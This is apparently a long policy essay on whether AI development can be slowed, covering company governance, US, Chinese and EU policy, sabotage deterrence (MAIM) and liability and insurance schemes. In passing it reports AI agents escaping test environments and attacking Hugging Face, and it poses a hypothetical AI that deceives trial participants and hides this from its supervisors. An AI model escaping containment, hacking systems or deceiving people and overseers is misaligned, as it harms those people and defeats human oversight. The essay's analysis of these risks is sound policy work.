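A concerned chief executive can slow a company only if its owners and directors permit it. Demis Hassabis may be concerned, but he doesn't have final control over Google DeepMind. It belongs to Alphabet, whose founders hold a majority of the votes, and he reports to Alphabet's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, who worries more about missing out. Mark Zuckerberg controls most of the votes at Meta, so no investor could stop him from slowing down, but he sees much less reason to.

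When Anthropic went public on 19 November 2026, it sold about $81 billion of shares, the largest public offering on record. According to *Fortune*, the buyers got almost no control. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees may not directly own Anthropic's stock, elects most of the directors. The seven founders together hold a special share that carries 50.1 per cent of the votes on almost everything else. If the founders decided to slow AI development, shareholders who objected couldn't vote them out.

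Shareholders could still sell. The company was worth about $1.75 trillion at the end of its first day of trading. If a founder owned 1 per cent of it, or $17.5 billion, and a slowdown cut the share price by a fifth, the stake would lose $3.5 billion in value. Each founder has pledged to give away 80 per cent of their shares, so good causes would lose $2.8 billion of that and the founder would lose $700 million. The pledge weakens the personal incentive to hurry, but a founder who cares about those causes has another reason to keep the price high.

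Employees would also lose money in a long pause, and they can leave. OpenAI's board had the legal power to dismiss Altman in 2023, but the dismissal failed because nearly all the staff took his side. A trust that tried to enforce a long pause at Anthropic might face the same problem. Many Anthropic employees fear the technology, so they might accept a pause more readily than OpenAI's staff accepted the dismissal, but their savings now depend on the company's share price.

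OpenAI changed its structure in October 2025. The non-profit foundation that controls it kept about 26 per cent of the new company, slightly less than Microsoft's share, and the right to appoint and remove its directors. The foundation also has a safety committee that can stop a release. As a condition of approving the change, the attorney general of Delaware required the directors to consider only the company's mission, not its profits, in safety decisions. These arrangements formally give a cautious director more support than most companies offer, but the foundation and the company have mostly the same directors, who are therefore largely supervising themselves.

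Altman has said that OpenAI will delay its public offering until it can "make confident safety decisions". A newly public company is under pressure to show growth every quarter, so the delay could make it easier to cancel another model. The delay also makes employees and early investors wait longer to sell their shares. But OpenAI doesn't need the stock market to keep building. Basu notes that it was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors at the same time, at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, and those investors will want growth too.

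Anthropic's leaked prospectus warned investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", and also described a path to a valuation of more than $2 trillion. The warning is weak evidence of restraint, because American companies fill a prospectus with every danger they can think of so that shareholders can't later sue them for hiding one. But investors who had read about the danger were still willing to pay for the shares. Each investor gets a share of the profits and, like Grace's client with the AI lawyer, adds almost nothing to the risk.

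### Whether anything slowed down

OpenAI and Anthropic kept releasing new products after the calls for restraint in September. OpenAI added safety information for two more models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, on 22 September, and for its always-on agents, called dots, a week later, according to its change log (OpenAI, 2026). Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 in November. OpenAI replaced the cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra with GPT-6.2 Astra, and at the start of December it opened its agents to people who pay $20 a month.

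The new models were also much more capable. The Remote Labor Index measures how often AI systems complete real freelance projects at least as well as a professional. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Anthropic reports a score of 41.3 per cent for Fable 5.2. Two models from September, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, scored about 21 per cent. A single test can exaggerate progress, but a doubling in two months suggests that the industry had not slowed down.

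Releases are an imperfect measure of pacing. A model that reaches customers in November may have finished most of its training before Amodei wrote his first essay. A company could in principle have released its finished models on schedule while delaying the next ones. Amodei also said that progress would still seem fast and that pacing didn't mean stopping training.

Spending shows no sign of a slowdown. Anthropic raised $81 billion two months after its chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked the industry to slow down. It could spend some of the money on safety, but its $1.75 trillion valuation doesn't rest on investors expecting it to hold back. Training runs would be the best evidence, but companies don't announce when they start one or how much computing power it uses. Outsiders will learn what happened in the autumn of 2026 only when the resulting models appear. Evaluators inside the companies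 could know much sooner, which is why Amodei considers their access key to verifying any promise to slow down.

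## What governments want from AI and what they fear

A government can order every AI company in its territory to slow down at the same time, which the companies say they can't arrange among themselves. But no government can order its rivals to slow down, and each hopes to gain a great deal from AI.

The largest benefit of AI to governments may be military. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes AI weapons that could wreck a rival's power grid or find its missile submarines. A country that could find the submarines might be able to attack without fearing retaliation, so its rivals' nuclear weapons would no longer deter it. Governments want such weapons and fear that someone else will get them first.

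### The United States

Within days, President Trump rejected the September 2026 calls for a slowdown, saying, "Whoever wins AI, wins." *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026) reports that he treated the question as how to beat China, called the AI companies' concerns a hoax, and wrote that the country needed only a "strong and smart (high IQ) president" to keep it safe. David Sacks told the companies to slow down on their own if their unreleased models frightened them, which ignores their fear of falling behind.

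Trump also has an economic reason not to slow AI development. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, investment in AI could reach 2.5 per cent of American GDP in 2027, and AI shares fell in the week of the calls for restraint. If a slowdown halved that investment, spending worth more than 1 per cent of GDP would disappear, though some of it would have gone on imported chips. Voters would notice the loss before the next election, but they might never know that the slowdown had prevented a catastrophe.

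Yet in June the same government banned two of Anthropic's models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, for about two weeks because it feared that people could get around their cybersecurity safeguards. Garekar explains that it had to use export control law because the United States has no law specific to AI safety. Hacking is a familiar threat to national security, and the government already employed people to stop it, so officials could act without believing that AI might cause human extinction.

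American export controls mainly restrict sales of advanced AI chips to China. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) reports that Washington tightened them again in November. The controls slow China's progress rather than AI development as a whole. A bigger lead could in principle let American companies slow down with less risk of being overtaken, but so far the government has tried to extend the lead rather than use it this way.

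Some members of Congress want to go much further than the companies. In September Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and any system with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development, and create a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence. The magazine *Reason* objected in *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026) that the ban would cover systems people already use.

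The bill is very unlikely to become law while Trump is president, because he could veto it and Congress would need two-thirds of each house to override him. Republican losses in the November midterm elections make a narrower bill more plausible. Casar now calls a ban on recursive self-improvement a priority for the next Congress. Amodei has asked for speed limits with a similar purpose, so at least one leading company might support part of it.

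### China

Chinese officials describe the danger more openly than Trump does. In November 2026 *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, published the essay *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* It warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet.

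An essay in *Qiushi* doesn't commit the Chinese government to anything. China is also behind in the AI race, so it would lose less than the United States from rules that mostly restrained the leading country. But *Qiushi* tells party officials which views are safe to hold, and an official who worries about losing control of AI can now cite the essay.

China's economic planning agency said on 3 November that the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life of an AI system, according to ifeng's *China fits AI with a 'safety valve'* (2026). The law's text is not yet public, so it is too early to judge. China already has a power that Washington had to improvise in June, because since 2023 companies have had to pass a security assessment before offering a chatbot to the Chinese public. Much of that assessment concerns politically forbidden content, but officials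 could use the same procedure to hold back a model that was dangerous in other ways.

China is meanwhile promoting AI heavily at home and abroad. A 2025 government plan aims for more than 90 per cent take-up of AI agents and smart devices by 2030. At a conference in Shanghai in July 2026, China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, most of them poorer. Asia Times (2026) reports a consensus among Chinese commentators that tighter American controls will only push Chinese firms to become self-sufficient. If they are right, the chip controls will slow China for a few years, after which Washington will no longer be able to put pressure on its industry.

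### The European Union

Europe has the strongest legal powers over frontier AI but very little of the industry. Since 2 August 2026 the EU's AI Act has allowed the European Commission to evaluate general-purpose AI models, restrict their sale and fine their providers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with €50 billion in yearly sales could face a fine of €1.5 billion. The act's code of practice names loss of control as one of four risks for companies to assess, alongside weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation.

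The law may soon face its first big test. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on 4 December that the Commission plans to formally investigate Anthropic and OpenAI, possibly before the end of the month, because their agents had escaped from test environments and hacked other systems. Some lawyers think the law doesn't cover these incidents because it exempts research. If they are right, European regulators will have the most power over a model after its release, which is too late to prevent an incident like the attack on Hugging Face.

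Strict rules cost Europe less than they would cost the United States, since most of the companies that would pay the fines are American. European leaders worry more about depending on those companies. When they met in Dublin in November, Commission President Ursula von der Leyen described plans for seven "gigafactories", large computing centres that would cost about €30 billion in total, and said that Europe needs at least €500 billion to become technologically independent. The EU's envoy for industrial AI wants Europe to have 15 per cent of the world's computing capacity by 2030. All the countries outside the United States and China together have about a tenth of the capacity in the largest known clusters.

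Seven gigafactories would cost less than half of what Anthropic raised from investors in one day, so Europe is unlikely to speed up the AI race much by itself. But if the spending did create European frontier AI companies, they would lobby in Brussels against the rules that now fall mostly on foreign companies.

### A hotline for AI incidents

The United States and China have agreed on one modest measure. On 20 September 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed to Chinese officials in New York that the two countries warn each other about serious AI incidents. Stanciuc (2026) notes in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* that the proposal did not include chip controls. Xi Jinping made a state visit to Washington later that week, and both governments then announced a communication channel for incidents and a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI. *U.S.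 And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two governments using different terms, with the American statement referring to "SI incidents", from Trump's preferred term "super intelligence", and the Chinese one to "AI incidents".

Like the hotline that Kennedy and Khrushchev set up after the Cuban missile crisis, the channel could help the two governments clear up misunderstandings quickly. Suppose an American company's agents escaped from a test and broke into a Chinese power grid. Chinese commanders might mistake this for an attack by the US government. American officials could call to explain that it was an accident, and perhaps how to shut the agents out.

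Such a call depends on officials knowing about the incident. Governments own their nuclear weapons, but an AI company might take days to understand what its agents had done, and might not want to tell anyone. A government that sends a warning also admits that it has lost control of something, which is embarrassing and possibly useful to a rival. As of mid-November, neither side had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

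Bessent said before the next summit that the two countries also expected to share methods for testing models before release and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command" (quoted in *US-China AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). The dialogue includes no commitment to slow AI down (*US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China*, 2026). In Shenzhen on 19 November, Xi called for cooperation to keep AI under human control, and Trump opposed global rules that might constrain it (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026).

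Trump and Xi get on well enough. Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, reports that they hugged, held hands and met for the third time in a year. An adviser at a Washington consultancy told Ng that both sides might prefer to start with something easy, such as farm trade, and build trust from there. The hotline is also easy in this sense, because neither side has to give up any of its AI programme to use it.

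### Deterrence by sabotage

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang think that governments could restrain each other without a treaty. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang founded the data company Scale AI. They call their idea Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. Under MAIM, a state that tries to dominate the world through AI can expect its rivals to sabotage the project.

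Imagine that the United States launches a crash programme to build superintelligence. If the Americans lose control of it, it may kill everyone, including the Chinese. If they keep control of it, they may be able to dictate terms to China. Chinese leaders therefore have a reason to stop the programme in either case, and they could do so in increasingly violent ways:

1. They spy on the developers.
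2. They secretly damage the project, for example by corrupting its training data or making its chips fail more often.
3. They openly launch cyberattacks on its data centres or power supply.
4. They bomb those sites.
5. They threaten targets that have nothing to do with AI.

This proposal avoids a weakness in Shulman's argument, which requires builders to believe that their own AI could kill them. Trump can dismiss that danger as a hoax and still worry that China will fear the AI enough to wreck a data centre worth tens of billions of dollars.

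Hendrycks and colleagues think that states are already in this position, because AI projects are easy to attack. Nobody can currently defend a data centre above ground against hypersonic missiles, and building one deep underground could take three to five times as long. They also doubt the alternatives, and expect a voluntary moratorium to fail because armed forces want the abilities it would forbid and neither side could check that the other had stopped.

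### How sabotage compares with nuclear deterrence

Nuclear deterrence works partly because an attack is hard to miss. Radars and satellites can detect missiles within minutes, though they sometimes give false alarms. A bid for AI dominance would be harder to detect, because a government would have to work out what people were doing inside a data centre.

Hendrycks and colleagues expect spies to be able to watch most AI companies, since a single unknown flaw in an iPhone or in office messaging software may be enough. But they also want companies to guard their models much better so that terrorists can't steal them, and that would keep out foreign spies too. As a solution, they suggest that an AI could inspect a rival's code on site and report only whether the rival was keeping to agreed limits. Both sides would have to trust that AI before anyone could rely on its reports.

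Poor detection would lead to attacks on harmless projects. Suppose China watches 50 American training runs a year, and one of them is a real bid for dominance. Its spies recognise a real bid 90 per cent of the time and wrongly suspect a harmless run 10 per cent of the time. They will suspect about six runs a year, and 84 per cent of those suspicions will be wrong. If they wrongly suspected only 1 per cent of harmless runs, 35 per cent of their suspicions would still be wrong.

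It is also unclear what should provoke an attack. A nuclear explosion is unmistakable, and leaders know in advance that it would bring retaliation, whereas AI improves gradually. Hendrycks and colleagues draw the most important line at fully autonomous AI research, in which AI systems design their successors without people. AI already does part of this work. If its share rises from 60 to 70 per cent, and later to 80, no single increase seems to justify a war. Neither Washington nor Beijing has published a threshold for calling the other about AI or for bombing a data centre.

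Hendrycks and colleagues note that training runs often go wrong for ordinary reasons, so an attacker using the lower levels of sabotage could damage one without anyone suspecting it. That makes sabotage safer for the attacker but useless as a warning, because a company that blames a software bug has no reason to give up. Engineers might also make the opposite mistake, blaming China for a real bug and asking their government to hit back.

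The higher levels are risky because the target can retaliate with nuclear weapons. Under MAIM, a state has to attack first to carry out its threat, whereas in the nuclear standoff each side is safe as long as neither attacks. History gives some reason to doubt that a state would attack first. The United States let the Soviet Union build a bomb and end the American monopoly. It considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s, as Hendrycks and colleagues mention, but didn't attack, and China tested a bomb in 1964. Israel did bomb an Iraqi reactor in 1981, but Iraq had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with.

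Sabotage also does less lasting damage than a nuclear strike. Engineers can restart a training run from a saved copy, so a rival might have to attack repeatedly, and the victim would learn from each attack how to defend itself. The victim might also hide its work or hurry to finish before the next attack, just as a government that fears losing its missiles has a reason to launch them early.

MAIM would probably work best against the plan that Hendrycks and colleagues most want to prevent, a single government project in a desert compound visible to satellites. It is much less suited to the current race, in which several companies improve their models every few months and sell them to the public. It may be more realistic as a bargaining tool. A government that fears sabotage might admit inspectors to show that a data centre is harmless, and those inspections could later support a proper agreement.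 Hendrycks and colleagues don't expect the standoff to last for decades, and they think better verification could help end it.

### Why governments spend so little on prevention

Governments can also reduce some risks without slowing AI or threatening anyone. They can stockpile protective equipment, develop prototype vaccines, make laboratories safer and get better at tracing engineered germs. Shulman expects frightened governments to protect themselves. Yet Shulman and Thornley argue in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* that governments spend far too little on such protection, even by the standards of ordinary cost-benefit analysis.

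They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least five billion people. They use the philosopher Toby Ord's estimates of the risks over the next hundred years, which are 10 per cent for an AI catastrophe, 3 per cent for an engineered pandemic and 5 per cent for a full-scale nuclear war. Together these give a 17 per cent chance of at least one, or about 1.85 per cent per decade if the risk is constant. Since five billion is at least five-ninths of the world's population, an average American has about a 1 per cent chance of dying in such a catastrophe in the next ten years, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

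There are about 340 million Americans, so a programme that removed just one-hundredth of this risk would save 34,000 of their lives on average. If each life is worth $10 million, the US government should be willing to pay up to $340 billion for such a programme over the decade. The calculation leaves out foreigners and future people. Shulman and Thornley exclude future people deliberately, because most voters have only limited concern for them, and a government that gave them full weight might have to demand ruinous sacrifices from people alive today for a tiny reduction in the risk of extinction.

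Their estimates are open to question, since Ord's figure for AI is a personal judgement and a nuclear war might kill far fewer than five billion people, but the argument doesn't need exact numbers. If the risk from AI over the century were 1 per cent instead of 10, an American's risk of dying in one of these catastrophes would still be about 0.5 per cent per decade, and the programme would be worth half as much. It is harder to know whether a given programme would remove even one-hundredth of the risk. That is plausible for better vaccines and protective equipment but less certain for AI, where researchers disagree about what would help.

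Free riding can't explain the low spending, at least in a country as large as the United States, because the benefit to Americans alone would justify the cost even if every other government contributed nothing. As with fuel subsidies, the main explanation must be domestic politics.

Politicians have little incentive to reduce the risk, partly because, as with nuclear disarmament, they leave office before a catastrophe is likely to happen. At 1.85 per cent per decade, the chance of a global catastrophe in any four-year term is below 1 per cent, but a president who spent $34 billion a year on prevention would have to justify the expense immediately.

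Voters give politicians little credit for prevention. *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Healy and Malhotra, 2009) found that American voters rewarded presidents for relief spending after a disaster but not for spending on preparation, although each dollar of preparation saved about $15 of later damage. Floods and hurricanes happen every year, so voters have many chances to learn which presidents prepared well. They have never seen a global catastrophe, so they may give even less credit for preventing one.

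Even a recent disaster may not persuade a government to pay to prepare for the next one. In March 2022, when Covid had killed nearly a million Americans, President Biden asked Congress for $88 billion over five years to prepare for pandemics and other biological threats. Congress didn't provide the money.

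## Ways to make builders bear more of the risk

Builders may take too much risk because most of the harm falls on other people, because they underestimate the danger, or because they could lose to a rival if they were more cautious. Each of these problems needs a different remedy. The threat of a lawsuit won't do much to deter a company that doesn't believe it will cause harm, and convincing the company of the danger won't help if it is more afraid of losing to its rivals.

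### Companies that can't pay for the harm

The usual way to make a company bear the cost of harming others is to let the victims sue it. But a company can't pay more than it owns. Suppose a company worth $1 trillion releases a system with a 1 per cent chance of causing $100 trillion of harm. The expected harm is $1 trillion. But the company has only a 1 per cent chance of losing its $1 trillion, so its expected liability is at most $10 billion, and it will go ahead for any profit above that.

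Economists call a company judgment-proof when it could cause more harm than it can pay for. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) showed that such companies do too many dangerous things and take too little care over them. An electricity company with $100 million of assets, for example, may build a nuclear plant that could cause billions of dollars of losses, and then spend too little on making it safe.

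How much care such a company takes depends partly on the legal rule. Under strict liability, it pays for any harm it causes, however careful it was, while under negligence it pays only if it failed to take reasonable care. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, Ramakrishnan argues that negligence works better for enormous harms. He imagines an AI company with $5 billion of assets that might cause a $200 billion disaster and can choose among three levels of safety. The costs below include safety spending and the expected loss.

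| Safety spending | Chance of disaster | Cost to the company under strict liability | Cost to society |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million | 1% | $60 million | $2.01 billion |
| $50 million | 0.5% | $75 million | $1.05 billion |
| $200 million | 0.1% | $205 million | $0.4 billion |

Under strict liability, the company chooses the cheapest level. If a court would accept the middle level as reasonable care, a negligence rule would lead the company to choose it instead, because spending $50 million and owing nothing is better than an expected cost of $60 million. But if the court demanded the highest level, which is best for society, the company would rather spend $10 million and risk bankruptcy.

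Governments can avoid paying even when they have the money. A tribunal awarded people in the Marshall Islands more than $2 billion for the harm from American nuclear tests such as Castle Bravo, but the United States had provided only $150 million for compensation and did not make up the difference. Families have sued the AI developer OpenAI over suicides they blame on its chatbot. According to Ramakrishnan, several complaints allege that the company squeezed months of planned safety tests into one week. It is too early to tell whether such lawsuits make frontier models safer.

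### Damages for near misses

Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, proposes making companies pay for the risk of a catastrophe before one happens. If an AI system caused a small harm that could easily have been much worse, a court would add punitive damages for the catastrophe the company had risked.

Weil imagines an AI system that runs a drug trial and can't find enough volunteers. It deceives and pressures people into joining, and hides this from its supervisors. A hundred participants each suffer $100,000 of harm. The jury also finds that releasing the system carried a 0.2 per cent chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. The expected cost of that risk is $2 billion, which is split among the participants, so each receives another $20 million.

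The company would pay while it still had the money and courts could still make it pay. But $2 billion covers the whole risk only if every such release ends in a successful lawsuit. If only one in ten does, the damages would have to be $20 billion. Many companies couldn't pay that, so the judgment-proof problem would return.

American law would have to change first. Courts normally reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct, and they are reluctant to award many times the actual harm, while Weil's example has a ratio of 200 to 1. *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, a summary of the proposal, acknowledges that there is no precedent for basing damages on a disaster that didn't occur. A jury would also have to estimate the chance of a catastrophe, which experts can't agree on even roughly. Weil replies that every policy on AI risk depends on such an estimate,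 and that a jury at least knows how the system failed.

In the discussion of that summary, Weil concedes a more serious weakness. The threat of extra damages won't deter companies that expect few near misses, and companies might learn to prevent the small failures that cost them money without making a catastrophe less likely. Weil would therefore award the extra damages only to the extent that preventing the small harm would also have reduced the risk of catastrophe.

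Ramakrishnan's objection applies to ordinary damages too. Liability gives companies a reason not to investigate risks. A researcher's memo estimating the chance of disaster may become the victims' best evidence, so a cautious lawyer might prefer that nobody write it. A company that has already caused more harm than it can pay for may race even faster, hoping to earn enough to survive the lawsuit.

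The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents was arguably the kind of near miss Weil has in mind. Hugging Face asked OpenAI for a full log of the agents' actions and $100 million worth of computing power for community defences. OpenAI had not agreed by September, according to *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), a report by the Washington think tank CSIS.

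### Compulsory insurance

Weil also wants the law to require more insurance for models with more dangerous capabilities. A company couldn't release a model unless an insurer agreed to cover it or investors put up enough money to cover it themselves. The decision to release a model would then depend partly on someone who doesn't share in its profits but would lose a great deal in a disaster.

Shavell (2005), in *Minimum Asset Requirements and Compulsory Liability Insurance*, finds that compulsory insurance tends to strengthen a company's incentive to reduce risk when insurers can observe how much care it takes, and to weaken that incentive when they can't. If insurers can't observe care, a careless company pays the same premium as a careful one, and the insurer pays for the accident.

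Experience with insurance against cyberattacks is discouraging. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, conclude that insurers did little to reduce their customers' risk. Insurers judged security by questionnaires that missed important technical details, and based most premiums on a company's revenue or industry. An insurer that asked for a proper inspection risked losing the customer to a competitor. Some lawyers whom insurers sent to investigate attacks didn't want a record of which defences had been in place, because a plaintiff might use it.

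Many insurers would rather not cover AI. CSIS reports that US state regulators have approved more than 80 per cent of insurers' requests to exclude AI-related damage from company policies. One insurer, W.R. Berkley, proposed to exclude claims over "any actual or alleged use" of AI. *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026) reports that the exclusions were still spreading in November. Insurers can survive one customer's very large loss, but a fault in a widely used model could hurt thousands of their customers at once.

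OpenAI reportedly has up to $300 million of insurance cover for AI risks, which would pay for 0.15 per cent of the disaster in Ramakrishnan's example. Anthropic told investors that a catastrophic AI incident could exceed what insurers can cover (Sellers, 2026, *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*). If governments required full insurance against catastrophe tomorrow, no frontier company could buy it, so the requirement would amount to a ban. Someone who thinks the risk is far too high might welcome that, but a legislature that wanted a ban could pass one directly.

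### The cap on nuclear operators' liability

The United States faced a similar problem in the 1950s, when insurers wouldn't fully cover nuclear power plants. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, plant operators have to buy a set amount of private insurance. Since 1975, operators have also had to share any costs above that amount from an accident at any one plant, which gives each of them a reason to care how the others run their reactors. They owe nothing above a cap, which is now about $16 billion.

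The act applies to power plants rather than weapons. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, insurers paid out about $71 million, so the system can compensate victims of a modest accident. It is much harder to tell whether the system has made reactors safer, because strict federal regulation was also meant to make them safer. The cap can only weaken an operator's incentive to prevent the worst accidents.

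Abolishing the cap wouldn't fully restore that incentive. Japan sets no limit on what nuclear operators owe, but the Fukushima accident in 2011 cost far more than the plant's owner could pay, and the government had to rescue the company.

Yoshua Bengio has called for AI companies to be required to carry insurance, as nuclear plant operators are. Weil objects to copying the nuclear industry's cap on liability, because nobody knows how to make arbitrarily capable AI safe, whereas engineers know how to make a reactor safe and regulators can require it. CSIS points out that a nuclear accident happens at one of roughly a hundred known sites, all under one regulator, while a faulty AI model could cause losses at thousands of companies at once. It still recommends that Congress prepare a government backstop for the largest AI losses. That would help the victims, but unless AI companies paid for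 the backstop according to the risk they create, taxpayers would bear more of the risk than they do now.

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) also proposes limiting liability, but only for AI companies that volunteer for certification by private bodies that the government oversees. Certified companies would be protected from lawsuits over customers' misuse of their models. This makes sense if certification reduces risk more than the threat of those lawsuits would have.

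### Carbon prices

A carbon price makes emitters pay for each tonne of carbon dioxide, either through a tax or by making them buy permits from a limited supply. If the price is $100 a tonne, a cement company will make every cut that costs less than that and pay for the rest of its emissions. Unlike with liability, nobody has to trace a particular flood to the company's emissions. The company is also much less able to avoid paying by going bankrupt, because it pays as it emits rather than after the disaster.

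Weil thinks a similar tax would be hard to design for AI. A tonne of carbon dioxide does the same harm whoever emits it, but nobody can say how much danger a particular training run adds.

Carbon prices have reduced emissions. In 2024 Niklas Döbbeling-Hildebrandt and colleagues reviewed evaluations of 21 carbon-pricing schemes. Where the effect was statistically clear, the schemes had reduced emissions by 5 to 21 per cent, or by 4 to 15 per cent after a correction for journals' preference for publishing positive results. These reductions are well short of what is needed to limit climate change, partly because most prices have been low. The World Bank estimated in 2025 that carbon prices covered about 28 per cent of global emissions.

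Carbon prices are also easy to repeal, because voters notice the price whenever they buy petrol but can't see the warming it prevents. Australia abolished its price in 2014, two years after introducing it, and Canada stopped charging consumers in 2025.

### Making companies look for the danger

A company that doesn't believe in a risk will ignore it when planning, even if it would have to pay for the harm. Ramakrishnan therefore wants the law to require AI companies to investigate the dangers of their work, and to give independent experts the power to check that they do. One option is to make directors personally liable if their company causes a catastrophe after failing to hire outside investigators. Unlike a threat to fine the company for the catastrophe itself, this gives directors an easy way to protect themselves now, by hiring the investigators.

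California's transparency law requires large AI companies to report on their risks and safeguards. It caps the penalty at $1 million, even for an incident that kills more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion of damage. For a company worth over $1 trillion, that is less than a millionth of its value. Schwarcz and Wolff nevertheless support the emphasis on reporting over liability, because insurers and regulators can't judge which precautions work without records of what went wrong. They note that for two decades the United States left insurers to collect such records on cyberattacks, and the insurers failed.

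Companies will report more problems if doing so is unlikely to hurt them. American pilots can confidentially report their own mistakes to a system that NASA runs, and they often avoid a penalty by doing so. CSIS proposes a similar database for AI incidents. Confidentiality would partly address Ramakrishnan's worry that liability makes companies avoid looking for problems.

Some evidence from climate policy suggests that disclosure alone can change behaviour. After Britain required listed companies to publish their greenhouse gas emissions in 2013, Benedikt Downar and colleagues found that these companies cut emissions by about 8 per cent compared with similar European companies. But emissions are much easier to measure than the chance of losing control of AI, and the AI reporting laws are too new for anyone to have measured their effect.

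Outside tests can reveal dangers that a company would prefer not to find. But evaluators currently need the companies' permission to test their models, so they could lose access if they write a harsh report. Ramakrishnan adds that many evaluators used to work for the companies and may still own shares. A legal right of access would solve the first problem, and a rule against owning shares could solve the second.

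Sellers (2026) reports in *Anthropic slams the brakes on AI development (again). Should we be worried?* that at the end of November Anthropic asked for mandatory checks on AI and delayed training its next model. Delaying training is better evidence of restraint than delaying a release, because it slows the development of the model itself. But if only one company delays, its rivals can catch up.

### Rules that bind rivals

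Liability can make this worse if it applies in only one country. An American company that has to pay for its risks may fall behind a Chinese one that doesn't. Weil suggests a treaty under which each country would enforce the other's court judgments, but admits it may not be feasible.

Common rules with verification have worked best for nuclear weapons. The 1987 treaty on medium-range missiles let American and Soviet inspectors visit each other's bases and watch the missiles' destruction. By 1991 the two sides had destroyed 2,692 of them. Verification could expose cheating but couldn't keep either side in the treaty, which ended in 2019 when the United States withdrew, accusing Russia of having built a forbidden missile.

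No equivalent agreement exists for AI. Inspectors can count chips in a data centre much as they count missiles. Embedded evaluators could find out what the chips were doing if governments gave them the right to enter and report to the other side.

In 2015 the economist William Nordhaus proposed a "climate club" to stop countries from free riding on each other's emissions cuts. Members would adopt the same minimum carbon price and put a small tariff on all imports from nonmembers. The Montreal Protocol's trade ban was similar, but covered only the ozone-destroying chemicals and some products containing them, such as refrigerators.

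Suppose a country emits 500 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year and sells $400 billion of goods to club members. A 3 per cent tariff on those goods comes to $12 billion. If the country's exporters absorb half of that, staying out costs it $6 billion a year. At a carbon price of $25 a tonne, joining might mean cutting emissions by 15 per cent, which would cost about $0.9 billion, so the country would join. At $100 a tonne, it might have to cut emissions by 40 per cent, which would cost about $10 billion, so it would stay out and pay the tariff. In Nordhaus's much more detailed model, too, low tariffs could sustain a large club at a modest carbon price, but high prices were much harder to sustain.

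Nobody has tried the full proposal. The European Union came closest in January 2026, when it began applying a carbon charge to imports such as steel and cement. The charge is lower on goods whose producers have already paid a carbon price at home, so their governments have a reason to introduce one and keep the revenue. Importers don't start buying the necessary certificates until 2027, so it is too early to measure the effect.

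An AI club could sell advanced chips only to countries that accepted its safety rules. The United States already restricts chip sales to China, but it hasn't offered to lift the restrictions if China adopts such rules, so the restrictions give China no reason to adopt them.

### Sharing the prize in advance

Reducing the gains from winning would also make rivals race less. In 2020 Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed a Windfall Clause, under which AI companies promise to give away a large part of any extremely large profits. A company that thinks such profits are unlikely expects to give up little by signing.

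*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* adds a windfall clause to the model from *Racing to the Precipice*. In the earlier example, the leader was 0.3 ahead, and each team considered losing as bad as a disaster. The leader had to lower its safety level to 0.3 to avoid being undercut. If both teams pledge 80 per cent of a prize worth 1 to good causes, and value donated money at 60 per cent of money they keep, winning is worth 0.68 and losing is worth 0.48.

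The leader can then choose complete safety. The second team could still win by lowering its safety level to just under 0.7, but it would rather lose, because its expected payoff from winning that way would be slightly below the 0.48 it gets from losing. The leader's expected payoff rises from 0.30 to 0.68, even though it gives away most of the prize, and the second team's rises from zero to 0.48.

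The pledge could take effect only once every competitor had signed, so that no company would risk being the only one to give its profits away. Making the winner pay would be harder. A company with the world's most powerful AI might be able to ignore a court, and the others would have to trust, years in advance, that it would pay.

No frontier company has announced signing such a clause. OpenAI tried something similar in 2019, when it capped its investors' returns and promised the rest to its non-profit, but it dropped the cap in its 2025 restructuring. The cap didn't apply to OpenAI's rivals, so it couldn't have reduced their reasons to race.

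### When penalties and rewards backfire

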